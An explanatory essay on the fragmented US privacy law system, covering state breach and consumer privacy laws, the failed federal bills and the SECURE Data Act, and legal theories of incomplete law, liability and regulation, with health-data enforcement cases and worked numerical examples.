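Congress had not passed a general privacy law, so the states began to add their own. In April 2002 an intruder got into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including legislators. The employees learned of it weeks later. That year the legislature passed the first law requiring organisations to tell people when certain unencrypted personal data had leaked.

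California's breach notification law spread because the disclosures it required gave other states information they had lacked. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told some 35,000 Californians that it had sold their information to criminals posing as legitimate customers. Officials elsewhere asked whether their own residents were affected, and the company went on to notify more than 100,000 other people. Dozens of states passed breach laws over the next few years, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, did so in 2018. But these laws apply only when data get out without authorisation, so they do not require a company to notify anyone when it sells the same data on purpose.

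California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, but it put almost no limit on what the policy could permit. The FTC can sue a company over false statements in its policy, so the state law gave the federal agency more promises to enforce. This effect reached well beyond California because few companies wanted a separate website for one state. The law also led companies to write policies so broad that they would be hard to break.

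Illinois passed a law for one type of data after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and people in the state worried about who might buy its database. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of a face, hand or eye. Injured people can sue, and can claim $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. The act predates most commercial face recognition but covered it because legislators had listed types of measurement rather than particular products. They also exempted financial institutions subject to the federal law of 1999, so the state law's scope depends partly on the federal one.

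California's general privacy law began as a proposed initiative for the November 2018 ballot, funded by Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. That March, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the campaign went on to submit more than 600,000 signatures. Companies disliked the proposal's broad right to sue, and legislators knew it would be very hard to amend a law passed by voters.

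Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a similar law by 28 June, which it did, about a week after publishing the text. The resulting law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives people the right to see their data, delete it, and stop companies from selling it. It allows private lawsuits only over data breaches. In 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart initiative, which strengthened the law and created a state privacy agency.

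### The Virginia pattern and the current count

In early 2021 Virginia passed the law that became the template for most later states. Both that law and California's let companies collect what they like as long as they tell people, leaving it to them to object. Virginia's is weaker mainly in enforcement. It creates no special agency and doesn't let individuals sue, and companies get 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. It also defines a sale of data as an exchange for money, so trading data for services doesn't count. But Virginia is stricter about sensitive data such as health and religion, requiring consent in advance where California only lets people limit how companies use it.

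How the pattern spread is disputed. Caitriona Fitzgerald told Congress that technology companies wrote the original draft in Washington state and took it to Virginia when it failed. She said they then promoted it elsewhere so that they could present it to Congress as a consensus (StateScoop, *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws*, 2026). The order of states she described matches the known history of the text, but the alleged long-term plan is harder to establish.

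Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds that nearly all the state laws rely on notice and choice, with fines typically between $5,000 and $10,000. All of them exempt data that federal sectoral laws already cover. Even a comprehensive state law therefore applies only to data the federal statutes leave out, and hospitals, banks and other organizations still face different rules.

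Recent amendments have made several of the laws stricter. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data and limits collection to what a company needs for the product the customer asked for. Fitzgerald counts twelve states that make companies honour a browser setting that lets users refuse the sale of their data on every site at once. Delaware's amendments will add nervous-system data to its sensitive category and require companies to check the outside firms that receive their data, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley.

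Maryland's limit on collection matters most for hard-to-foresee harms. The usual rule lets a company collect data for any purpose it discloses. Fitzgerald recounts that Connecticut's attorney general called this an "exploitable standard", since a company can write its list of purposes as broadly as it wants. Under Maryland's rule, a use the product doesn't need is suspect even if no legislator thought of it.

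By November 2026, twenty-three states had enacted comprehensive privacy laws, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a statement from an association of technology companies. Nineteen of these laws are in force. The other four, in Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, were enacted in 2026 and have not yet taken effect. According to Wiley's alert, the Louisiana and Oklahoma laws take effect in January 2027 and Alabama's in May 2027. Vermont's follows in 2028. Some counts add a Florida law, most of which applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

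### Why the bills of 2022 and 2024 failed

Both parties in Congress say they want a national privacy law, and they have come close to writing one, but they disagree about state laws and private lawsuits. Republicans and most businesses want a national law to replace state laws, while Democrats and consumer groups want to keep strong state protections and let individuals sue. Both bills included an obvious compromise, which was to replace state laws in exchange for letting individuals sue.

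| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Both parties in the House | Leaders from both parties and both chambers | Republicans in the House |
| State laws | Replaces most general privacy laws, with a list of exceptions | Replaces more, with some exceptions | Replaces any law that "relates to" its provisions |
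| Private lawsuits | Yes, but limited | Yes, but limited | No |
| Limit on collection | What the requested product or another permitted purpose needs | What the requested product or another permitted purpose needs | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
| Furthest step | Passed the House committee 53–2 | Passed a House subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing |

In 2022 the compromise satisfied nearly everyone on the House committee, but Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill's enforcement was too weak. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, said it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law. The bill never reached the House floor.

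Cantwell then negotiated the 2024 bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes the bill's preemption of state laws as very broad and notes that lawmakers from California and other states resisted losing their own laws. The US Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* argues that the bill preempted too little, because it displaced only state rules that its own provisions "covered". House Republican leaders opposed the bill's right to sue. Civil rights groups withdrew their support when a new draft removed protections against discrimination. In June 2024 the committee cancelled its vote minutes before the meeting.

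The bargain also gets harder to reach over time. When only California had a general law, preemption took little away from most states' residents. Each new state law makes a federal law more valuable to businesses, but it also adds members of Congress who would have to tell voters that they had voted to override it. Kate Goodloe of BSA said at the 2026 hearing that earlier bills may have had an easier task because fewer states had acted.

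### The SECURE Data Act

On 21 April 2026, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act in the House. A working group of Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee had written it over the previous year without Democrats. They modeled it mainly on Kentucky's privacy law, a member of the Virginia family, according to LaCasse in *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*.

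According to the law firm Hunton (2026), the bill would cover companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 Americans a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, as well as smaller ones that earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling data. People could see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated profiling. Companies would need consent to handle sensitive data, and a parent's consent for anyone under 16. Data brokers, which sell information on people they have no direct relationship with, would have to join a public register. Organisations covered by HIPAA or Gramm-Leach-Bliley would be exempt, so the law would remove divisions between states but keep health and finance, two of the largest sectors, under separate rules.

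Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it. Before suing, they would have to notify the company and give it at least 45 days to fix the violation, and this requirement would never expire. Suppose compliance costs $4 million and regulators detect 40% of violators. A company that waits for a notice before complying spends $1.6 million on average, instead of the full $4 million, and pays no penalty as long as the regulator accepts the fix. Many state laws have the same weakness, though in some the requirement expires after a few years.

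The preemption clause is the broadest part of the bill. The Supreme Court has called similar "related to" clauses "deliberately expansive". Fitzgerald thinks the bill would displace comprehensive privacy laws, breach notification laws in all fifty states, the Illinois biometric law, eavesdropping statutes and common-law claims for invasion of privacy. If courts agreed about eavesdropping, future users in a similar position to Flo's could not rely on the California law that Flo's users used to win their case against Meta. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, more cautiously expect the bill to displace consumer privacy laws and data-broker registers, and "possibly" some sectoral laws. Courts have also declined to preempt laws with only a remote connection to the federal subject, so Fitzgerald's list is probably closer to the maximum than to the likely result.

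Members split along party lines at the subcommittee's hearing on 3 June. Its Republican chairman, Gus Bilirakis, called it "unacceptable" that millions of Americans live in states with no comprehensive law. Three of the four witnesses broadly agreed with him. Goodloe argued that the state laws shared a common structure but were starting to diverge under some 30 amendments. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small firms lack the lawyers to follow so many rules, and Tyler Bridegan, who used to enforce Texas's privacy law, said Congress could now see which state provisions worked.

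Fitzgerald, the fourth witness, went too far when she told the subcommittee that the bill was "weaker than the weakest state law". Iowa's law, for example, doesn't give people the right to correct their data, and the bill would. Residents of the 27 states without a comprehensive law would gain several rights, although they might lose some narrower ones. Her criticism of the bill's limit on data collection is stronger, because a company would choose the purposes that define its own limit. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, added that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data.

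Some Republicans also had doubts. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Kat Cammack of Florida argued that companies should have to ask before sharing anyone's data, and that Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he clicks "yes" without reading. Outside Congress, the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group NetChoice supported the bill (Miami Herald, 2026). California's privacy agency and a coalition of 18 state attorneys general opposed it.

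LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) shows no formal step after the bill's referral to two House committees in April, and LaCasse found no companion bill in the Senate. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Pallone is in line to lead the House committee after that, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). At the June hearing he said he still hoped for a compromise like the 2022 and 2024 bills. He will face the same disagreement over preemption, which would now displace 23 state laws, and a Republican president who can veto any bill Congress passes.

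Meanwhile, Congress continues to work on privacy law sector by sector. In June, leading House members agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill that include provisions on privacy and data brokers, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported. By August, Congress was considering a rewrite of the financial privacy law, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026).

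### A considered choice or an accident of politics

Defenders of the sectoral approach can point to the deliberation behind it. The 1973 committee considered and rejected a central regulator. The 1977 commission spent two years studying the private sector and concluded that different records needed different rules. There is a good argument for that view. A single consent rule would work badly for both hospitals, which have to share records in an emergency, and lenders, which need to keep some unfavorable information about borrowers on file. In 2000 Congress received an explicit request for a general online privacy law but did not act on it.

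The 1973 committee wanted one code for everybody, and the 1977 commission wanted separate rules covering all the main kinds of record. Congress adopted neither plan, and it enacted few of the commission's proposals for private companies. A planned sequence of sectoral laws would presumably have begun with the most harmful disclosures. Instead, Congress protected video rental records eight years before it passed any general statute on medical privacy, and then missed its own deadline for the medical rules.

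The way these laws passed is better evidence of why they are piecemeal than the scandals, which are easy to pick out afterwards. Five of the seven federal statutes passed as parts of larger bills: on banking in 1970, crime in 1994, health insurance in 1996, government spending in 1998 and financial mergers in 1999. Congress can attach a short privacy provision about drivers or children to a bill it needs to pass anyway. A general privacy law draws opposition from too many industries and committees to be attached this way, so it has to pass on its own. Congress would therefore probably have produced sectoral laws whatever its members thought of a general one.

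Congress seems to have deliberately rejected a general law and a central regulator, at least in the 1970s, but events and available bills largely decided which sectors got protection. No committee compared the supermarket's record of vitamin purchases with the hospital's record of a pregnancy and decided that the supermarket's was harmless, so the lack of federal protection for the supermarket's record is poor evidence that Congress thought the risk acceptable.

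## Why rules written for known harms miss new ones

Congress wrote its privacy statutes for particular kinds of record-keepers, which did not include supermarkets. More thorough drafting would have left fewer gaps but could not have closed them all. In *Incomplete law*, Pistor and Xu (2003) explain why, using a theory adapted from the economics of contracts, where it is widely accepted that no contract can cover everything that might happen.

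A complete law would specify every potentially harmful act so clearly that nobody needed to interpret it. Real laws fall short because they have to apply to many people for a long time, and legislators can't foresee every situation. A legislature can be more exact when it writes a law for a single case. American states once did this for companies, passing a separate act to incorporate each one. As states passed more of these acts, allegations of corruption also grew, and in 1897 Delaware amended its constitution to ban the practice.

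Some incomplete laws, such as theft statutes, list specific acts and leave others out. Other incomplete laws describe a bad outcome in general terms without saying which acts count as causing it. Accident law, for example, makes people pay for carelessly damaging property.

New technology exposes gaps in laws that list specific offences. In the late nineteenth century, some German households connected to power lines without paying. The criminal code defined theft as taking a thing belonging to someone else, and Germany's supreme court acquitted the defendants because it did not regard electricity as a thing. Extending the statute by analogy would have punished people for an act that no law had clearly prohibited. The legislature added a separate offence in 1900. English and American courts, which had more freedom to adapt the law, asked only whether a person could appropriate electricity.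 New York eventually made "theft of services" a crime, which covers unpaid train rides as well as stolen power.

### Courts that wait and regulators that look

When a law is incomplete, somebody has to decide how it applies to a new case. Pistor and Xu compare legislatures, courts and regulators in this role. A legislature may take years to act. A court can adapt the law faster, but it has to wait for someone to sue, since a judge who went looking for cases would no longer be impartial.

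Waiting for victims to sue works badly when the law is unclear. Victims who can't tell whether the law covers their harm may not sue, so courts get no chance to clarify the law. If somebody does sue, the harm has usually happened already. Pistor and Xu (2003) call the result "deterrence failure" in *Law enforcement under incomplete law*.

A regulator can monitor an industry, open an investigation without a complaint, stop a practice before it does damage, and then update the rules with what it has learned. Pistor and Xu compare this to traffic policing. An officer can stop a driver who has broken no rule but is driving oddly, test them for alcohol and keep them off the road, although only a court can convict them.

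Under this theory, regulators do better than courts when the harm spreads to many people and is hard to repair, and when the dangerous conduct is similar enough across companies for an agency to describe and monitor it. Medicines, aviation and nuclear power meet both conditions. A company director's duty of loyalty to shareholders meets neither, because directors can betray shareholders in too many ways to list and the losses mostly stay within one company. Legislatures have largely left that duty to judges.

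Regulators are expensive, and so is complying with their rules. Regulators can ban useful activity or miss harmful activity, and an agency that both writes and enforces rules has a lot of power. Pistor and Xu assume that legislators, judges and regulators all try to serve the public. They set aside capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, as a secondary problem. Their assumption is a large one for a patchwork, since officials in Buzbee's regulatory commons ignore problems because acting isn't in their interest.

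### The evidence from share fraud

Pistor and Xu test the theory on the history of financial markets, where people kept finding new ways to cheat investors. In 1867 an English court considered a prospectus that omitted a contract saddling the new company with another firm's huge liability. The court imposed no liability for the omission because the statute did not require companies to disclose contracts. Parliament then required every prospectus to give the dates of the company's contracts and the names of the parties. This did little for investors because the dates and names did not show what the contracts contained.

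In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), a company's prospectus said it had the right to run its trams by steam, when it had permission for only part of the track. The House of Lords excused the directors because they had honestly believed the statement, however careless they had been. A year later Parliament made directors liable for careless statements in prospectuses. The Lords did not accept until 1963 that people who relied on careless statements in other fields might have a legal claim.

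The London Stock Exchange gradually took over some of the work. After a wave of fraudulent share-selling in the 1930s, and under threat of government intervention, it demanded more information from companies and checked it more closely. It eventually required whatever information an investor would need to make an informed judgment, a standard broad enough to cover tricks nobody had yet tried. In the United States, 39 states had passed their own securities laws by 1933, and the New York Stock Exchange policed the companies it listed. Congress then created a national system, soon run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could write rules, investigate and halt share offerings. In Germany, the upper house of parliament kept control of the listing rules, which changed slowly, and the country had no federal securities regulator until 1994.

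These histories are good evidence that legislatures and courts fell behind, but weaker evidence that regulators solved the problem. Pistor and Xu don't measure fraud before and after the regulators arrived, and Germany's stock market had many other troubles in the twentieth century. One of their examples suggests that giving an agency powers is not enough. From 1948 Britain's Department of Trade could investigate companies and sue on behalf of shareholders, but it acted only when there were signs of fraud or misconduct and the damage had been done.

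### Coverage and enforcement as separate numbers

Pistor and Xu distinguish the question of whether a law covers an act from the question of whether anyone can prove that the act took place. The condition for taking a precaution, set out earlier, used a single chance q that the company would have to pay. That chance is really a product of two numbers: the chance c that a rule covers the harm, and the chance e that someone successfully enforces the rule if it does. The company's saving from the precaution becomes:

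saving = c × e × (p₀ − p₁) × D

In the running example, a $4 million precaution prevents $8 million of expected harm. Suppose the harm is new and the company's lawyers think there is a 50% chance that some existing rule covers it. If enforcement succeeds 40% of the time, the precaution saves the company an expected $1.6 million (0.5 × 0.4 × $8 million), so the company will not spend $4 million on it.

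| | Coverage (c) | Enforcement (e) | Saving to the company | Takes the $4 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules with gaps | 0.5 | 0.4 | $1.6 million | No |
| One law with no gaps, same enforcement | 1.0 | 0.4 | $3.2 million | No |
| Separate rules with gaps, perfect enforcement | 0.5 | 1.0 | $4.0 million | Breaks even |
| Broader law and better enforcement | 0.8 | 0.7 | $4.5 million | Yes |

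Fragmentation mainly reduces the range of practices that rules cover. If one rule applies to hospitals and another to banks, a company that is neither may be free to do what both rules prohibit. Merging the rules would close this gap, but it would not by itself give enforcers more staff, make secret practices easier to detect, or help victims find out who harmed them. Enforcement can therefore stay weak under any system, though overlapping authorities can strengthen it.

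Merging the patchwork into one law would still not cover every harm, because a legislature listing harms would omit the ones it hadn't thought of. How much a merger helps with those depends more on the laws' wording than on their number.

### Specific rules and general standards

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more effort to write because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use because drivers have to guess what a court would call reasonable, and courts have to decide.

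Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to research and write, while a standard costs an extra $20,000 in legal advice and court time each time the question arises. The rule is cheaper if the question arises more than 100 times, so rules suit common, repetitive conduct. When a harm has never happened, lawmakers have no experience from which to write a rule, so a standard is more suitable.

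A specific rule almost certainly covers the acts on its list but no others, while a standard covers a much wider range of acts with less certainty. A more detailed list is still not a standard, because lawmakers have to decide in advance what goes on it. Connecticut's chatbot law combines the two, applying a standard of reasonable foreseeability to a fixed list of harmful interactions.

Waiting for enough experience to write a good rule makes a technology harder to control, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive, partly for political reasons. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust to a technology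 as it spreads, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct controls.

In an international review of AI safety research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

General standards partly solve this problem, because a legislature can pass them before it knows which harms will occur. The FTC's ban on unfair practices was in place decades before the internet. But somebody still has to apply the standard to the new technology, and by then an industry may depend on the practice. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse, so that harms discovered late do less damage.

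### When liability works and when regulation does

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that whether society should rely on lawsuits after an accident or safety rules before it depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because it lets a company choose its own precautions, and the company tends to understand its product better than an official does. Liability also costs less to run. Shavell (2012) points out that a court examines a company's care only if harm occurs, while an inspector has to check companies that will never hurt anybody.

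The other two considerations often favour regulation. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as a $30,000 risk, because a court can't collect more than they have. A start-up with millions of users is in the same position. Many injurers also never face a suit, either because the harm is spread thinly over many people or because nobody can trace it to its source. A period tracker that passes on its users' answers is a good example, since users can't see the data leave their phones.

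Liability and regulation can also support each other. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Used alone, that standard demands too much of the safest companies and too little of the most dangerous. If companies also face liability, the regulator can set a lower minimum, and the more dangerous companies will exceed it to avoid paying damages. This works only if liability is strong enough to make some companies do more than the minimum. When the expected penalty is as low as in the example above, only the regulator's standard makes companies take precautions, and no specific standard exists for a harm that nobody has identified.

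### Foreseeability and strict liability

Negligence law can miss new harms even though it is a general standard. It requires only the precautions a reasonable person would have taken, and a reasonable person takes none against a danger they could not have anticipated. Even a careless defendant may escape liability if the harm was of a different kind from the one that made the conduct careless.

Two cases about the same fire had opposite outcomes under this test. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding on a wharf set the oil alight, and the wharf and two ships burned. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from Australia, rejected the wharf owner's negligence claim. The spill was careless and the crew could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but according to the evidence in that case, nobody could reasonably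 have expected it to burn on water. Five years later the same court ruled for the owners of the two ships. They had presented evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire, and preventing the spill would have cost nothing.

Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable depends as much on how it describes the harm as on the evidence. A company that leaks fertility data can surely foresee a loss of privacy, but it might not foresee that a prosecutor will use the data as evidence of an illegal abortion. If the court calls both "misuse of personal data", the harm was foreseeable, but perhaps not if the court asks whether the company could have foreseen the specific chain of events. The first victims of a new technology bear most of the risk that a court will find their harm unforeseeable, because once their cases have been in the news, companies find it much harder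 to argue that they could not have foreseen the next injury.

Strict liability avoids some of these problems because a company must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The company therefore has a reason to investigate its own products, as in the earlier example of a $1 million study, and to take precautions that work against many dangers at once, such as releasing a product to a few users first. It may also decide that an activity is too risky to undertake.

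But even under strict liability, companies that underestimate a risk take too little care, as Shavell finds in an extension of his 1983 model. Suppose the company in the running example believes that the chance of harm is 3% when it is really 10%. The precaution removes four-fifths of the risk, so the company expects it to save 2.4% of $100 million, or $2.4 million. The company therefore declines to spend $4 million on the precaution, even if it is certain to pay for any harm. A regulator that knows the true risk could require the precaution. If the regulator doesn't know the risk either, it can at most look for early signs of harm and act on them quickly.

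Strict liability, as courts apply it, can also fail to cover the same unforeseeable harms as negligence law. In much of American product law, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its *foreseeable* risks. European law makes producers liable without proof of fault, but it generally excuses them if scientific knowledge at the time of release did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

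### Health data outside the health privacy law

HIPAA's privacy rules cover a doctor or therapist only if that person sends certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. A therapy service that charges its customers' credit cards may therefore fall outside the rules. Most period trackers also fall outside them. Location brokers, which buy and resell data on the movements of people's phones, don't treat patients. When Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, none of these businesses existed in anything like its present form.

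Enforcers had to rely on older and more general powers. The table lists six cases, including Flo's.

| Company and year | What it did | Who acted, and under which power | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copley Advertising, 2017 | Sent anti-abortion advertisements to phones near clinics | Massachusetts attorney general, general consumer protection law | Promise not to do this in Massachusetts; no payment |
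| Flo (period tracker), 2021 | Shared data on periods and pregnancies with analytics firms | FTC, ban on deceptive practices | Independent review and a duty to ask users; no payment |
| GoodRx (drug discounts), 2023 | Shared users' medications and conditions with Facebook, Google and others | FTC, breach notification rule and ban on unfair and deceptive practices | $1.5 million penalty; no sharing of health data for advertising |
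| BetterHelp (online therapy), 2023 | Gave Facebook, Snapchat and others email addresses that revealed who had sought therapy | FTC, ban on unfair and deceptive practices | $7.8 million for refunds; no sharing of health data for advertising |
| Premom (ovulation tracker), 2023 | Shared fertility data with Google and an analytics firm | FTC, breach notification rule and ban on unfair and deceptive practices; Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia | $100,000 federal penalty and $100,000 to the three local governments |
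| X-Mode (location broker), 2024 | Sold precise location data that could reveal visits to clinics | FTC, ban on unfair and deceptive practices | No sale of sensitive location data; no payment |

Copley had run its campaigns in other states, but the Massachusetts attorney general obtained the promise before the company had targeted any clinic in Massachusetts. The general wording of the state's consumer law made this early action possible, but the promise applied only to Copley's conduct in that state.

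The breach notification rule came closest to the kind of lawmaking that Pistor and Xu want from regulators. In 2009 Congress ordered the FTC to write the rule, which required companies that stored people's health records online to notify users of a breach. The FTC did not enforce it for more than a decade. When the agency settled with Flo, two commissioners complained that it should have used the rule. That September the commissioners voted three to two for a policy statement applying the rule to health apps and treating the sharing of data without permission as a breach. The dissenters objected that the agency was rewriting the rule without following the usual procedure. The FTC used the rule against GoodRx in 2023 and amended its text in 2024 to confirm the new reading.

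Unlike the general ban, the rule let the agency fine a company for a first violation. GoodRx's fine was still less than one day's sales, based on its 2022 revenue of roughly $770 million. BetterHelp's refunds came to about $10 for each of some 800,000 customers. The orders to stop sharing data probably cost both companies more, because they had used the data to find new customers. Even so, a company watching these cases would have learned that it could share health data for years and face little penalty beyond an order to stop.

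The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. This requirement keeps the agency from punishing harmless conduct, but it also makes it hard to act before victims come forward. In August 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, a broker whose location data could allegedly reveal who had visited abortion clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion two months earlier, so a record of a clinic visit could now do damage that it could not have done when the broker collected it. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in May 2023 because the agency had not adequately alleged that the sales were causing or likely to cause substantial injury. The judge let the case proceed in February 2024, after the agency added more detail.

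In 2023, Washington state passed the My Health My Data Act, which protects health information whichever kind of company holds it, lets individuals sue, and restricts the use of virtual boundaries around clinics to track or target visitors. Its definition of health data includes conclusions a company draws from other kinds of information, so the act could cover a supermarket that infers a pregnancy from a purchase of vitamins.

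### Whether general standards discourage useful activity

Broad standards can leave companies unsure what the law prohibits, and cautious ones may then avoid activities that are legal and useful. The judges in *Derry v. Peek* raised this concern in 1889, fearing that liability for honest mistakes would drive respectable people out of company promotion and leave it to the disreputable.

Calfee and Craswell (1985) show in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that a vague standard can make companies either too cautious or not cautious enough. A company that might not have to pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to reduce it. But taking more care also improves the company's chance of meeting the standard and paying nothing. Only the company gains from this second benefit, which can lead it to take more care than is best for society.

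Suppose a company's activity causes $10 million of expected harm and has a 40% chance of being found unlawful in court. The company's expected damages are $4 million. An extra precaution would reduce the expected harm to $9 million, a gain to society of $1 million. If the precaution also cuts the chance of losing in court to 30%, expected damages fall to $2.7 million. The company saves $1.3 million, so it would take the precaution even if it cost $1.2 million, which is more than the precaution is worth to society. If the precaution cuts the chance only to 38%, expected damages fall to $3.42 million and the company saves $580,000. It would then refuse a precaution that cost $700,000, although society would gain from it.

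The chilling effect of a vague standard is strongest when a little extra caution greatly reduces the chance of being found liable and the damages are high. Calfee and Craswell find that the effect disappears if a company that breaks the standard pays only for the harm beyond what lawful behaviour would have caused. A company just over the line then owes almost nothing, and the remaining danger is too little caution. The common advice to divide damages by the chance of punishment can be a mistake under a vague standard, since it may make an overcautious company even more cautious.

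The FTC's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices may deter companies even though a first violation usually brings no fine, because an investigation alone can be ruinous. In 2013 the agency brought a case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, over a leaked file with data on about 9,300 patients. LabMD stopped operating the next year, and its owner blamed the investigation. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order because it told the company to maintain "reasonable" security without saying what that meant. An agency can still apply a broad standard to a new practice, but the LabMD ruling gives it good reason to spell out in its orders what a company must do.

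Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks that new, specific statutes discourage useful activity more than old, general ones do. In Dickinson's account, legislators panic about a technology and write rules that soon go out of date and that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford to follow. One example is a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to stop operating in the state. Dickinson thinks courts can deal with new technology case by case, using the ordinary law of fraud, contract and accidents. Pistor and Xu agree about the weaknesses of lists but doubt that courts are enough. The health data cases support their doubt, since most users had no way of knowing they had anything to sue about.

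Another answer is to give companies some certainty in advance. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage innovation, and that a regulator can help by setting safety standards. Companies that met the standards would be immune from suit in some situations and face lower penalties in others. Full immunity would remove a company's financial reason to look for hard-to-foresee dangers that the standards leave out, while lower penalties would preserve some of it.

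## Why national and state rules weaken at borders

The examples so far assume that lawmakers consider everyone their rule affects, and that enforcers can reach any company that breaks it. Both assumptions can fail when a product crosses a border. Lawmakers answer to their own voters, so they may choose a rule that is too weak or too strict for people elsewhere. Even a well-designed rule has little effect if the company is abroad and has no reason to obey it.

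### Rules that ignore outsiders

Suppose a company sells the same version of a product everywhere, and one state regulates it with a rule of strictness x. The rule's protection is worth 100x to all users combined, and compliance costs companies and customers 50x². The net benefit to everyone, 100x − 50x², peaks at 50 when x = 1.

The state's legislators count only the benefits and costs that fall on their own residents. If the state gets a share b of the benefits and a share c of the costs, they maximise 100bx − 50cx², which gives x = b/c.

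| State's share of benefits | State's share of costs | Strictness it chooses | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | All | 0.2 | 18 |
| One fifth | One fifth | 1 | 50 |
| One fifth | One tenth | 2 | 0 |

A state that is home to the whole industry, while most users live elsewhere, corresponds to the top row and regulates too weakly. A state with many users and few developers corresponds to the bottom row. Its rule eliminates the whole net benefit, but the state itself gains 40 in benefits for 20 in costs. Even a small state picks the best rule for everyone whenever its share of the costs matches its share of the benefits.

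*Interstitial Federalism*, an article on shared resources that cross boundaries, warns that jurisdictions whose boundaries are too narrow can push burdens onto others. When several states regulate the same product, they can correct a rule that is too weak more easily than one that is too strict. Any state can add a stronger rule, but none can loosen a neighbour's, so a company selling a single version in all of them has to meet the strictest rule.

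The model also assumes that legislators know how much harm a rule would prevent. If they see only half of it, the industry's home state chooses 0.1 instead of 0.2, which makes a weak rule weaker. The state in the bottom row chooses 1 instead of 2, which happens to correct a rule that was too strict. Overly strict states are still not a reliable safeguard, because nobody knows in advance how much harm legislators have missed.

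### Spreading, splitting, withdrawing and moving

A strict rule can change what companies do far outside the territory where the rule applies. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers that had to meet the standards to sell in California's huge market had reason to build cleaner cars for other places too, and other states copied the standards. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined "Brussels effect" for the same process when the European Union sets the rules. In Bradford's account, a rule spreads this way when it is strict, the market is too large to abandon, the regulator is capable, the people the rule protects can't easily move elsewhere, and selling different versions is impractical or expensive.

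To see how market size and the cost of separate versions affect a company's choice, suppose it earns $20 million a year in a strict state. Complying there costs $2 million, and applying the same rule everywhere else would cost another $8 million. If running two versions costs $5 million, the company splits its service, because that costs $7 million in total, compared with $10 million for applying the rule everywhere. If running two versions costs $12 million, it applies the strict rule everywhere. If it earned only $6 million in the state, it would withdraw in both cases.

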